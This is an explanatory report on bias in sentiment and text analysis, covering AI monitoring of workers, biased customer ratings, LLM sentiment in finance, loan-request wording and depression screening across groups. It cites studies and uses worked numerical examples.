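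In 2023 the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members, and most felt that AI tools had increased monitoring and the discipline linked to it. Union members may be more critical of their employers than other workers, so the results may not represent the whole industry. In a statement that year, Ameenah Salaam of the CWA named three products, Cogito, CallMiner and XSell, whose makers claim they measure such things as tone of voice and speaking pace.

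Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills and probate, uses an OpenAI system to score its staff's calls. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) summarises a whistleblower's account in *The Guardian*. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, and managers use its pass and fail scores to analyse performance. One employee said that it "just feels really dystopian". The firm replied that reviewing every call keeps standards consistent and improves coaching, and that it had received no formal complaints. The lack of formal complaints is weak reassurance when the staff who object will only speak anonymously. The firm's callers are often bereaved, so any score that counted their sadness against the employee would be misleading.

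Fast-food chains have begun to measure friendliness as well. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports that 500 of the company's US restaurants were trying out headsets that can track when staff say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". This works like a lexicon with a handful of entries, so a worker who greets a regular customer with "The usual? How's your mum?" would get no credit for it. People Matters, a human resources publication, quotes Burger King's chief digital officer as saying that the company was also working on ways to capture tone.

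Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called scoring workers on warmth or friendliness "sort of pseudoscience" and said it could penalise accents or disabilities. To answer that criticism, an employer would have to show that the scores match how customers felt about the service, and do so equally well regardless of how a worker speaks.

Burger King says the headsets are for coaching and "not about scoring individuals". But other fast-food scores already lead to discipline. For *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, Waite (2026) interviewed a Domino's delivery driver in Texas whose shop uses an app to score each trip from 0 to 100. The driver said managers write up anyone who scores below 85, and the system eventually locks them out. The app scores driving, not sentiment, but a manager could apply a similar cut-off to friendliness.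 QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), a trade summary of Waite's report, adds that such scores can influence scheduling and job security.

AI feedback can also help workers. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*, describes an experiment at a US software company. Agents who chose to consult frequent AI-generated feedback improved on a performance measure, but adding a comparison with colleagues reduced the gain. Because the agents chose to read the feedback, the result supports voluntary coaching but not rankings or score-based bonuses.

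### Men's and women's reviews

A company that relies on sentiment scores will give more attention to the customers whose reviews its software interprets most accurately. Two studies of TripAdvisor reviews by UK residents suggest that in 2018 such software was more accurate for women than for men.

*Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) tested a lexicon-based tool on hotel and restaurant reviews. The tool had more trouble detecting men's sentiment, because men expressed it less explicitly. Adjusting the lexicon for each gender didn't solve the problem. Thelwall later suggested that the main differences might lie in words and phrases that don't appear in a lexicon. For example, changing the value of "wonderful" won't help the tool detect praise from a guest who writes "Did the job".

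Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, trained classifiers on reviews to predict from the text how many points out of five the reviewer had given. The data included equal numbers of men's and women's reviews at each rating, so neither group could look more positive just because it had stayed in better hotels. For classifiers trained on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.78 for women and 0.76 for men. The gap was small, but the classifiers were more accurate on women's reviews in almost every comparison, for restaurants as well as hotels.

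Training a classifier only on men's reviews sometimes made it slightly more accurate for men, but using more data helped more. A classifier trained on 1,000 reviews by men was always less accurate than one trained on 2,000 reviews by men and women. Splitting the training data by gender would therefore usually reduce accuracy.

Small differences in accuracy can still lead to a wrong business decision. Thelwall gives the example of a company that compares a product with its upgraded version. Suppose women prefer the new version, men prefer the old one, and equal numbers of people like each. Software that detects women's opinions better will make the upgrade look more popular than it is.

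The classifiers' predictions matched men's ratings less closely than women's. Thelwall concludes that more of men's opinions go undetected, but the gap could also arise if men's ratings fit their own words less well. Thelwall also had to infer gender from first names, which meant discarding about 70% of the data. The trained classifiers only counted words and short phrases, so the results may not apply to LLMs. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025) used posts about the 2023 earthquake in Morocco to test a correction for gender bias that developers apply after training.

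### Correcting the share of unhappy customers

A company can't work out from a correlation how many complaints its software misses. It needs to know how often the classifier catches comments from dissatisfied customers and how often it wrongly flags comments from satisfied ones.

In this invented example, a hotel chain receives 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 30% of the comments in each group are dissatisfied. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of satisfied comments as dissatisfied. It correctly identifies 90% of dissatisfied comments from group A but only 70% from group B, whose members complain less explicitly.

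| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied comments | 300 | 300 |
| Dissatisfied comments caught | 270 | 210 |
| Satisfied comments wrongly flagged | 35 | 35 |
| Total flagged | 305 | 245 |
| Reported dissatisfaction | 30.5% | 24.5% |

Group A's figure is nearly right only because the 35 false alarms offset the 30 missed complaints. Group B's figure is 5.5 points too low, so the chain would wrongly conclude that group B is happier. If the chain phones everyone whose comment the software flags, 30 dissatisfied customers in group A and 90 in group B will not get a call. But staff who mainly serve group B benefit, because they appear to get fewer complaints than equally good colleagues.

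If the chain knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards to the true share. Let *t* be the true share of dissatisfied comments, *c* the share of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of satisfied comments that it wrongly flags. The reported share *r* is then

*r* = *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

and rearranging gives

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For group A, this is (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30. For group B, it is (0.245 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.30. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

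The formula needs separate error rates for each group. If the chain used the average catch rate of 80% for both, it would estimate 34% for group A and 26% for group B. The correction would then widen the false gap from 6 points to 8.

To measure the rates, people have to read and label a random sample of each group's comments, including those the classifier called satisfied. The chain also has to know each customer's group, which it may not be able to ask about. A small sample gives imprecise rates. If the chain measured group B's catch rate on 100 dissatisfied comments and found 70%, the true rate could easily lie between 61% and 79%, which would put the corrected share between 26% and 35%. The chain would have to read about 330 comments to find those 100. It would need to repeat the work whenever it updated the software or customers began to write about different things.

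Thelwall suggests a simpler correction: multiplying men's results by a fixed factor to make up for their undetected opinions. In this example, group B's factor would be 0.30 / 0.245 = 1.22. But suppose the hotels improve and only 10% of group B is dissatisfied. The software will report 11.5%, because false alarms now outnumber missed complaints. Multiplying by 1.22 gives a worse figure of 14%, while the formula still gives 10%.

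Even the full formula corrects only the share of customers who are unhappy. The chain would learn that about 90 unhappy customers in group B were missing from its list, but not who they were. The formula also can't reliably correct one worker's rating. If the software flagged none of a receptionist's 20 comments from group B, the formula would give an impossible dissatisfaction rate of about -8%.

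### When the customer is prejudiced

Even a sentiment classifier that makes no mistakes passes customers' prejudice on to the employer. Some customers judge the same service more harshly when a Black worker or a woman provides it, so these workers can get unfair ratings. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of an American restaurant chain that found evidence of customers discriminating by race and gender. A paired-sentence test can't detect this bias, because it is in what customers write.

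The format of a rating system can affect racial discrimination in customer ratings. Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles analysed nearly 70,000 observations from a home-services platform that replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The platform didn't announce the change, so customers and workers couldn't prepare. The researchers published the study in *Nature* in 2025 and summarise it in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*.

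Under the old system, customers were less likely to give five stars to non-white workers than to white workers. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the change, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income.

The gap in ratings had been very small on average, according to a statement by DeCelles quoted in the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. It could still affect pay. In a hypothetical example, two workers each do 100 jobs well. One gets 90 five-star ratings and ten four-star ratings, an average of 4.9. The other gets 80 and 20, an average of 4.8. If the best pay rate requires an average of 4.85, only the first worker gets it. If customers rated with thumbs up or down instead, both workers would probably get 100 thumbs up, because customers usually mean four stars as praise.

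Botelho and colleagues also ran online experiments to find out why the change worked. On a five-star scale, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. These attitudes had less effect when participants rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In another version, the researchers kept the five stars but told participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Participants with stronger prejudices rated non-white workers more favourably than similar participants who did not get this instruction. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this the most interesting discovery. The result suggests that what customers think they are judging matters more than how many options they have.

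The evidence from the platform is strong because it involves real customers and real pay, but it comes from a single company. Something else that affected the gap might also have changed at the same time, although the experiments make that explanation less likely. The study covered only male workers, and Ravanera notes in a research brief on it that the effects on discrimination by gender, age and disability still need research. Thumbs ratings also don't change customers' attitudes, so a customer hostile enough to call good work bad can still do so.

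A two-option scale can't separate good work from excellent work, but the researchers argue that five stars hardly do so either, since 85% of customers already give the maximum, according to Murray, writing for Rice University's business school. When a company needs more detail, the researchers suggest asking several good-or-bad questions about specific parts of the job.

Sentiment analysis of written comments could undo the benefit of such a change by bringing back the fine distinctions that the thumbs had removed. VADER, for instance, scores "She did a great job" higher than "She did a good job". If customers write "great" a little more often about white workers, the gap will return even though everyone gets a thumbs-up. Rounding both scores to "positive" would remove this difference, but Botelho and colleagues studied ratings, so their result may not carry over to comments.

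Customer ratings can also hide bad service. People from under-represented ethnic and racial groups tend to rate poor service less negatively than white people do, according to research described in InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores*. If a bank keeps its Black customers waiting longer, their ratings and comments may therefore look no worse than anyone else's, and the bank would have to check the waiting times to find the problem.

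## Financial sentiment and text in lending

In finance, a sentiment score usually describes a company. A wrong score can cost investors money or make it harder for the company to raise funds, but a company has no race or sex, so bias between companies is not in itself discrimination between people. Scoring the wording of a loan request, however, means evaluating the person who wrote it.

### From text to trade

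The simplest trading signals come from headlines. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price in the short term. They scored "yes" (good) as 1, "no" (bad) as -1 and "unknown" as 0, then averaged the scores if a company had several headlines. Their simulated fund bought shares in companies with positive scores, bet against those with negative scores and closed every position within about a day.

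Traders used to score annual reports and earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions, mainly by counting positive and negative words. LLMs can also recognise that "growth slowed less than expected" is good news. Fortune (2025) describes a study by the data company S&P Global Market Intelligence in which the two methods gave similar signals, but the LLM strategies could have earned double the excess return in the past.

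### Why "tax" and "mine" look like bad news

Measuring sentiment by counting words requires a word list suited to the subject. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested a widely used Harvard list from psychology and sociology on 50,115 annual reports by US companies. Words that are not usually negative in finance made up 73.8% of the negative word count. "Tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses" accounted for more than a quarter of the count, and of these only "loss" is normally bad news. The list also counted "vice", which in these reports is usually part of the title "vice-president".

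Words like "costs" appear in almost every report, so counting them as negative mostly adds noise. Counting "mine" as negative is worse because it lowers the scores of one industry. The word made up over a quarter of the negative count in Coeur d'Alene Mines' 1999 report. "Cancer" similarly lowers the scores of drug companies, and "crude" those of oil companies. A mining company therefore gets a more negative score for describing its business, much as an applicant can lose points for mentioning blindness.

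Loughran and McDonald made a list of 2,337 negative words for finance, including "restated" and "litigation". Companies whose reports contained more of these words tended to have lower returns in the days after filing, while the Harvard list showed no such pattern. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of -0.021, and neither list helped to predict later returns. Giving less weight to very common words made the two lists perform similarly, so a few frequent words caused much of the Harvard list's problem.

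Finance lexicons also need updating. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that Loughran and McDonald's negative words became less negative in annual reports over time. In *The colour of finance words*, García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) used share-price reactions to classify words as positive or negative, and their lists predicted price movements better than Loughran and McDonald's. Managers can also learn to avoid listed words, which is one reason Loughran and McDonald made their list so long.

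### One headline with and without the name

An LLM doesn't need a word list, but what it has learned about a company can affect how it interprets the news. Glasserman and Lin tested this by replacing company names with "Blahblahblah". One of their questions was whether the headline "Pfizer to buy Allergan in 160 billion deal" was good for Allergan's shares.

| | Name kept | Name replaced |
|---|---|---|
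| GPT-3.5's answer | Bad news | Good news |
| Its explanation | Debt and integration problems | Potential growth |
| Score | -1 | 1 |
| Trade | Bet against Allergan | Buy Allergan |
| Result when the shares rose 6% | Loss of about 6% | Gain of about 6% |

The deal collapsed six months later and Allergan's shares fell 15%. GPT-3.5's training data may have included this, which would explain its pessimistic answer, but the question was about the short term.

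Information about later events in a model's training data can also make a strategy look too successful when researchers test it on old news, a problem called look-ahead bias. Glasserman and Lin use "distraction effect" for the other ways in which training data about a company changes the sentiment score. The next table compares average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs.

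| Headlines | Period | Names kept | Names replaced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| From the web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

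GPT-3.5's training data covered the first period, so the names should have helped. But returns were higher without them, which suggests that distraction reduced returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. The evidence is much weaker for the second period, when the two sets of headlines gave opposite results and neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) measured how a company's name changes the sentiment score an LLM gives. Seven LLMs rated about 10,000 passages from Japanese earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. Adding the name changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and 33% of GPT-3.5's, nearly always by one point. It raised 13% of GPT-4o's scores and lowered 5%, while it raised 3% of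 Claude 3 Haiku's and lowered 16%.

Some of these changes may be random, since an LLM can answer the same question differently twice and the study has no repeat run for comparison. But the paper's sample passage mentions Nissan, so leaving the name out of the prompt may not always have hidden the company. That would make the effect look smaller than it is.

### When the name is useful information

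When two sentences differ only in a person's name, such as "Ebony" or "Amanda", a different sentiment score is clearly an error, but a different score for two companies may be justified. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an announcement of 10,000 layoffs, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of cost control at a very profitable technology company. If software replaces both the company's name and the number, the two announcements become identical.

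Wu and colleagues tested how much anonymising earnings-call transcripts weakens sentiment analysis. A one-standard-deviation increase in GPT-4o-mini's sentiment score was associated with a share-price return 2.49 percentage points higher using the original transcripts and 2.33 points higher using anonymised ones. That loss is small, but scores from the original transcripts also predicted credit-rating cuts better, including after the model's training data ended. News headlines gave a similar but weaker result.

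This doesn't directly contradict Glasserman and Lin, who used an older model and hid only the company and its products, whereas Wu and colleagues also removed numbers, places and other names. Researchers still mask companies' names, but the better test is to compare results from the masked and unmasked text, as *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) does with analysts' reports.

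### Who bears the error

Smaller companies may lose out because LLMs learn more about famous ones. In *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), most of the models preferred large companies when given balanced arguments for and against investing. For six of the seven models in Nakagawa and colleagues' study, the companies that gained from being named were larger on average than those that lost, though most of the differences were slight. The exception was GPT-3.5, which favoured smaller companies, although the paper states the opposite. Distraction can also hurt large companies, as it did Allergan.

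Language models can score foreign companies too highly. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 4,978 companies listed in China. ChatGPT described the companies more positively than DeepSeek did. Its share-price forecasts were less accurate, and they were higher by 12.5% of the average share price. Investors who relied on these forecasts might have overpaid, and the companies could have benefited.

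The difference seems to come from missing news. It disappeared when the researchers gave both models summaries of Chinese news, and the models didn't differ on invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. ChatGPT was relatively pessimistic about companies whose good news had appeared mainly in Chinese media, so an investor can't assume that a model will always be too optimistic about foreign companies. Adding local news may help more than hiding the company's name.

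Unequal treatment of executives' words could be discrimination. De Amicis, Falconieri and Tastan analysed nearly 78,000 calls in *Sentiment Analysis and Gender Differences in Earnings Conference Calls* and found that female chief executives and finance chiefs sounded more positive than male ones. Another study, reported by Fortune (2022), found female finance chiefs less upbeat than male ones. The studies covered different executives and periods, and neither shows that a classifier misjudges women, because the women may really have spoken differently from the men.

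The evidence of bias among human listeners is clearer. Cohen Mohliver, Divakaruni and Fritsch, in *Equity Analysts Downgrade Stock Recommendations When Female CEOs Use Uptalk*, found that analysts downgraded companies when newly appointed female chief executives used rising intonation, but not when their male counterparts did. A model trained to predict analysts' reactions from recordings could learn the same bias.

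Harm to people from biased company scores is mostly hypothetical, as none of these studies traces a biased score to a lost job or an executive's pay. In a theoretical model by Nakagawa and colleagues, investors who use biased scores move the share price. If μ is their share of the market, *b* their average overestimate of the next price and *r* the interest rate, the lasting effect on the price is μ*b*/*r*. With a normal price of 1, μ = 0.20, *b* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.05, the price rises by 4% before the model's adjustment for risk. In their data, however, the companies that LLMs favoured did not consistently do better or worse afterwards.

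### Predicting default from a loan request

The best-known study of loan text is *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019). It analysed the 19,446 loan requests from 2007 and 2008 that received funding on Prosper, an American website where people borrow from other members of the public. Borrowers could write whatever they liked in a text box. Of the funded loans, 35% ended in default.

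One model used financial and demographic data, another used the text, and a third used both. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model with financial and demographic data ranked the defaulter as riskier 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The text-only model did so 66.7% of the time, and the combined model about 72.6%. Despite the small gain in accuracy, choosing the 1,000 most promising loans with the combined model would have earned $57,571 more on $1 million than choosing them without the text.

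Warm language can count against a borrower in these models, which don't calculate a sentiment score. The word "God" was twice as likely to appear in requests from borrowers who defaulted as in requests from those who repaid. Pleas for help, polite phrases and mentions of family or hardship were also associated with default, while "reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in requests from borrowers who repaid. A sentiment classifier would probably score "God bless you" as positive, so an audit of sentiment alone would miss the penalty for such language.

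The results come from one website just before and during a financial crisis, and they cover only people whom lenders had already accepted. They show that wording can help predict default, but not that lenders should use it.

### When words stand in for protected traits

A word can predict default merely because it indicates which group the borrower belongs to. In this invented example, two groups of 100 borrowers have different default rates, perhaps because one has less secure work. Within each group, borrowers who mention God are no more likely to default than those who don't.

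| | Group A (20% default) | Group B (10% default) | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention God | 50 people, 10 defaults | 10 people, 1 default | 60 people, 11 defaults (18%) |
| Don't mention God | 50 people, 10 defaults | 90 people, 9 defaults | 140 people, 19 defaults (14%) |

A model without information about the groups would treat the word "God" as a warning sign. This would mostly penalize group A, whose members use the word five times as often. If the model included each borrower's group, the word would add no predictive information.

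Netzer and colleagues partly checked for this by having people judge borrowers' race, sex and age from profile photos and including those judgements in the models. Religious words still predicted default, so race, sex and age are unlikely to explain the whole effect, although people couldn't always tell these traits from a photo. But credit discrimination law prevents lenders from basing decisions on such traits, and a model that omits them can capture part of their effect through the words. Religion is also a protected trait, and a borrower who writes "God bless you" may reveal it directly.

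Writing style can also reveal a person's background. Netzer and colleagues cite research linking long words to education and spelling mistakes to income, and they included both word length and spelling mistakes in their models. A spelling checker may count dialect words as mistakes, which would lower the score of someone who writes in dialect.

Human lenders have biases too, and those on Prosper also reacted to wording. They tended to avoid many of the phrases associated with default, but some phrases, including "God" and "God bless", predicted default more strongly than they predicted rejection by lenders. Replacing these lenders with a text model could therefore have made loans harder to get for religious borrowers in particular.

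Borrowers can now ask an LLM to write their loan requests. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* studies the possible effects by rewriting old Prosper requests with ChatGPT. Rewriting could hide spelling mistakes and religious phrases, but borrowers who wrote their own requests might then stand out more.

There is little public evidence that lenders use such models today. American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?*, an article about Netzer and colleagues' research, reported that US lenders made little use of text analysis at the time and that it was more common in less regulated countries. Netzer and colleagues cite a 2018 US government report on 11 online lenders' use of unconventional data. The examples they give of such data include rent payments, web browsing and social media activity, but not the wording of applications.

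Banks also keep text that their staff write about borrowers. In *Can soft information survive organizational distance?*, Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues studied how loan officers' notes influence a bank's head office when it lends to small businesses. If software scored those notes, an applicant could be denied a loan because of the officer's writing style or prejudice, and might never see the words that counted against them.

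## Mental-health screening from language

Researchers have built software that uses people's writing or speech to estimate whether they are depressed or at risk of suicide. It relies on some of the same cues as sentiment analysis, such as negative words, but its purpose is to find people who need help. If it works less well for one group, more illness in that group will go unnoticed.

### From words to a depression score

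On average, people with depression use more negative words and say "I", "me" and "my" more often, possibly because they focus more on themselves. A program can count such words. In "I can't sleep and I feel worthless", two of the seven words are "I" and one is clearly negative. A single sentence is weak evidence, so programs often combine hundreds of posts by the same person.

To turn the counts into an estimate, developers need people whose depression they have measured in another way. Many use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a person has had nine symptoms, such as low mood or poor sleep, in the past two weeks, with a total score from 0 to 27. They then find the combination of word counts that best predicts this score. Newer systems use embeddings instead of counts, or give an LLM a transcript and ask whether the speaker is depressed.

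### Why negative sentiment is not illness

A sentiment score describes a text, while depression is a condition that lasts for weeks and can affect sleep, appetite and concentration. Someone writing about a parent's funeral can sound sad without being ill. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* reports that about 34% of Facebook updates contain negative emotional language, so such language is too common to identify depression by itself. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* points out that a negative tone can also come from a passing mood, anxiety or temperament. Some classifiers also give lower scores to text that mentions mental illness, so a cheerful post about recovering from depression may score as negative.

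Depressed people can sound fine. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, an LLM missed depression in one patient who tried to present a positive self-image and in another who gave superficial answers.

Sentiment analysis of clinical notes measures the clinician's tone. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026) used a small LLM to label sentences in the notes of 29,005 emergency patients at a large US medical centre. On average, 28% of the sentences about patients diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder were negative, compared with 22% for patients with other diagnoses. A high share of negative sentences raised the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis more for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients.

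Valentine and colleagues treat negative sentences as a sign of clinician bias, but severe symptoms could lead to both a harsher description and the diagnosis. They consider this less likely because the LLM refused to label some of the most disturbing sentences. This is a weak argument because fewer than 1% of all sentences initially went unlabeled, often for other reasons. Whatever the cause, a model trained on such notes would partly learn how clinicians write about different patients.

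### Black and white Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the usual markers work equally well for Black and white Americans. Volunteers completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook posts. The researchers matched 434 Black participants with 434 white participants so that the groups had similar ages and the same mix of men and women. The typical participant had written more than 12,000 words.

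White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often. Black participants used "I" more overall, but their use didn't vary with depression. The researchers also examined 23 negative topics (groups of related words) that were more common among depressed people in the full sample. Five were linked to depression in white participants but not in Black participants. These concerned not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, feeling anxious and misunderstood, and despair. The other 18 showed no significant racial difference, so the study doesn't prove that Black people's language contains no signs of depression.

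Rai and colleagues next trained separate models on each group's posts and tested them on people whose posts were not used in training. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

| Type of model | Trained on | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics | Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
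| Embeddings | White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Embeddings | Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Measured by squared correlation, the best model explained about 15% of the variation in white participants' depression scores, but no model explained as much as 2% for Black participants. Training on Black participants alone did not help, and those models did slightly better on white participants than on other Black participants.

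The PHQ-9 questionnaire is unlikely to be the cause, because earlier studies found that it measures depression similarly across racial groups. The small sample may be part of the cause. Each model was trained on data from only about 350 people, with thousands of words and topics as possible predictors, so a larger sample of Black participants might reveal markers that were not detected in this one.

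De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting may matter more, because Facebook posts are public and people who face racism may have more reason to keep their distress for private conversations. De Freitas also suggests that newer models, trained on far more text, might interpret Black people's writing more accurately.

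*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) found racial gaps in how well classifiers detected depression among Twitter users. The study trained classifiers on two collections of users, half of whom had tweeted that they had a diagnosis of depression. It measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if a classifier catches every depressed user and flags nobody else. In the smaller collection, of 950 users, the F1 score was 0.77 for white women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger one, of 2,800, women of colour had the highest score, 0.91, and men of colour had the lowest, 0.45.

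The reversal for women of colour suggests that these scores depend heavily on a few people. One collection's training data had no Hispanic men, and the researchers had to combine Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group. They also inferred race from the wording of tweets, which will have put some people in the wrong group. Training on equal numbers from each group narrowed the gap in the larger collection, but mainly by making the classifier worse for everyone else. The score for men of colour rose from 0.45 to 0.48, while the score for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

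### Results from LLMs

One comparison of an LLM with an older model found the opposite racial pattern. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Mental-RoBERTa, an older model trained on mental-health text, on transcripts of interviews with 189 people who had completed a short version of the PHQ-9. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of depressed people a model correctly identifies as depressed and the share of other people it correctly identifies as not depressed. Guessing would score 0.50.

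| | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with depression | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Mental-RoBERTa | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The LLM did best for African Americans and was less accurate than the older model for white participants. This fits De Freitas's suggestion that private settings and newer models might help. But the data included only nine depressed African Americans, so missing one more of them would lower the share the LLM detected by 11 percentage points.

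GPT-4o-mini caught 81% of depressed women and 74% of depressed men. The published figures imply a wider gap in false alarms, with the model wrongly flagging about 36% of men without depression and 23% of women without it. Junias and colleagues gave the model a fairness score of 0.93 out of 1, but their measure ignores false alarms.

LLMs can recommend too much psychiatric attention when a text states the patient's group. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, changing details such as race, income and housing. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, as Junias and colleagues report. This is compatible with the Facebook results,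 because an LLM could refer too many patients whose notes call them Black and still miss depression in posts by Black people that never mention race.

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) cites a study by Bouguettaya and colleagues in which four LLMs mostly gave the same psychiatric diagnoses whatever the patient's race, but often recommended different treatment for African Americans.

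Gender bias varies between models. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of general emergency triage, changed only the patient's gender and name. Among Hispanic patients, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman's case as less urgent 2.8 times as often as the man's. Among Asian patients, GPT-4.1-Nano more often rated the man's case as less urgent.

The patient's language also affects screening. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 the same social media posts in English and Chinese. The models underestimated the severity of depression more often when the posts were in Chinese. Software had translated the posts, so some of the effect may come from lost nuance. But GPT-4o also expressed more stigma when it answered Chinese versions of standard questionnaires, which people had translated and checked.

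Translating posts can make screening less reliable. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, translated posts in six languages into English and back. GPT-4o's best F1 score for detecting suicidal thoughts in Portuguese tweets fell from 0.94 to 0.87. On posts in their original language, good LLMs often matched or beat earlier systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.91 on Bengali posts about depression, compared with 0.76 for an earlier model. Ministral, a small LLM, reached only 0.43.

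The language in which a model is most accurate can depend on who is in the sample. Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, tested seven models, including BERT and GPT-2, on transcribed speech in English, Spanish and Dutch. They report that accuracy was generally highest in English, but six of the seven models did better in Spanish than in English before the samples were balanced by age and gender. Balancing by gender alone made no significant difference.

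These studies compare races, genders or languages, not dialects. A classifier that mistakes joking in African American English for anger could plausibly misjudge distress too, but this would need to be tested separately. Better tools for dialects could help many people in places with few doctors. Nigeria has fewer than 300 psychiatrists for over 200 million people, according to *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026).

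### Missed cases and false alarms

In this invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 100 people in each group are depressed. The program catches 80% of the depressed people in group A and 60% in group B. In both groups, it wrongly flags 10% of the 900 people who aren't depressed. The last column shows what happens if the clinic lowers the cut-off for group B until the program catches 80% there too.

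| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people caught | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Depressed people missed | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 | 220 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 47% | 40% | 27% |

The last column assumes that scores follow bell curves with equal spread. In group B, the average score for depressed people is 1.53 standard deviations above the average for people without depression. To catch 80% of depressed people, the cut-off has to be 0.84 standard deviations below their average, which is 0.69 above the average for people without depression. About 24% of people without depression score higher than that. Screening with the lower cut-off catches 20 more depressed people but also produces 130 more false alarms.

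Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens next. A missed person may go without treatment and, in the worst case, die by suicide. A false alarm does little harm if a nurse asks a few questions and finds nothing wrong, but it could do serious harm if the police turn up at someone's home or an employer learns of the result. A clinic might reasonably accept 220 false alarms, but a program that reports people to their employer should not.

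Test results can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. Half the people in Aguirre and colleagues' data had depression, but the researchers put the real rate at about one in ten. If 500 of the 1,000 people in group A were depressed, the same program would catch 400 of them and raise 50 false alarms, so 89% of the people it flagged would be depressed instead of 47%. Suicide risk is harder to screen for because it's rarer. If five people in 1,000 were at risk, the program would catch four of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

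A program can also detect depression at equal rates across groups and still be useless. One correction that Junias and colleagues tried made Mental-RoBERTa catch about 98% or more of the depressed people in every racial group, but the model also flagged about 85% of people without depression.

### Prototypes and tools in use

Most of these models are research prototypes. Rai said that such models can't diagnose mental illness but show promise for screening, in a US National Institutes of Health news release that Medical Xpress republished as *AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans* (2024).

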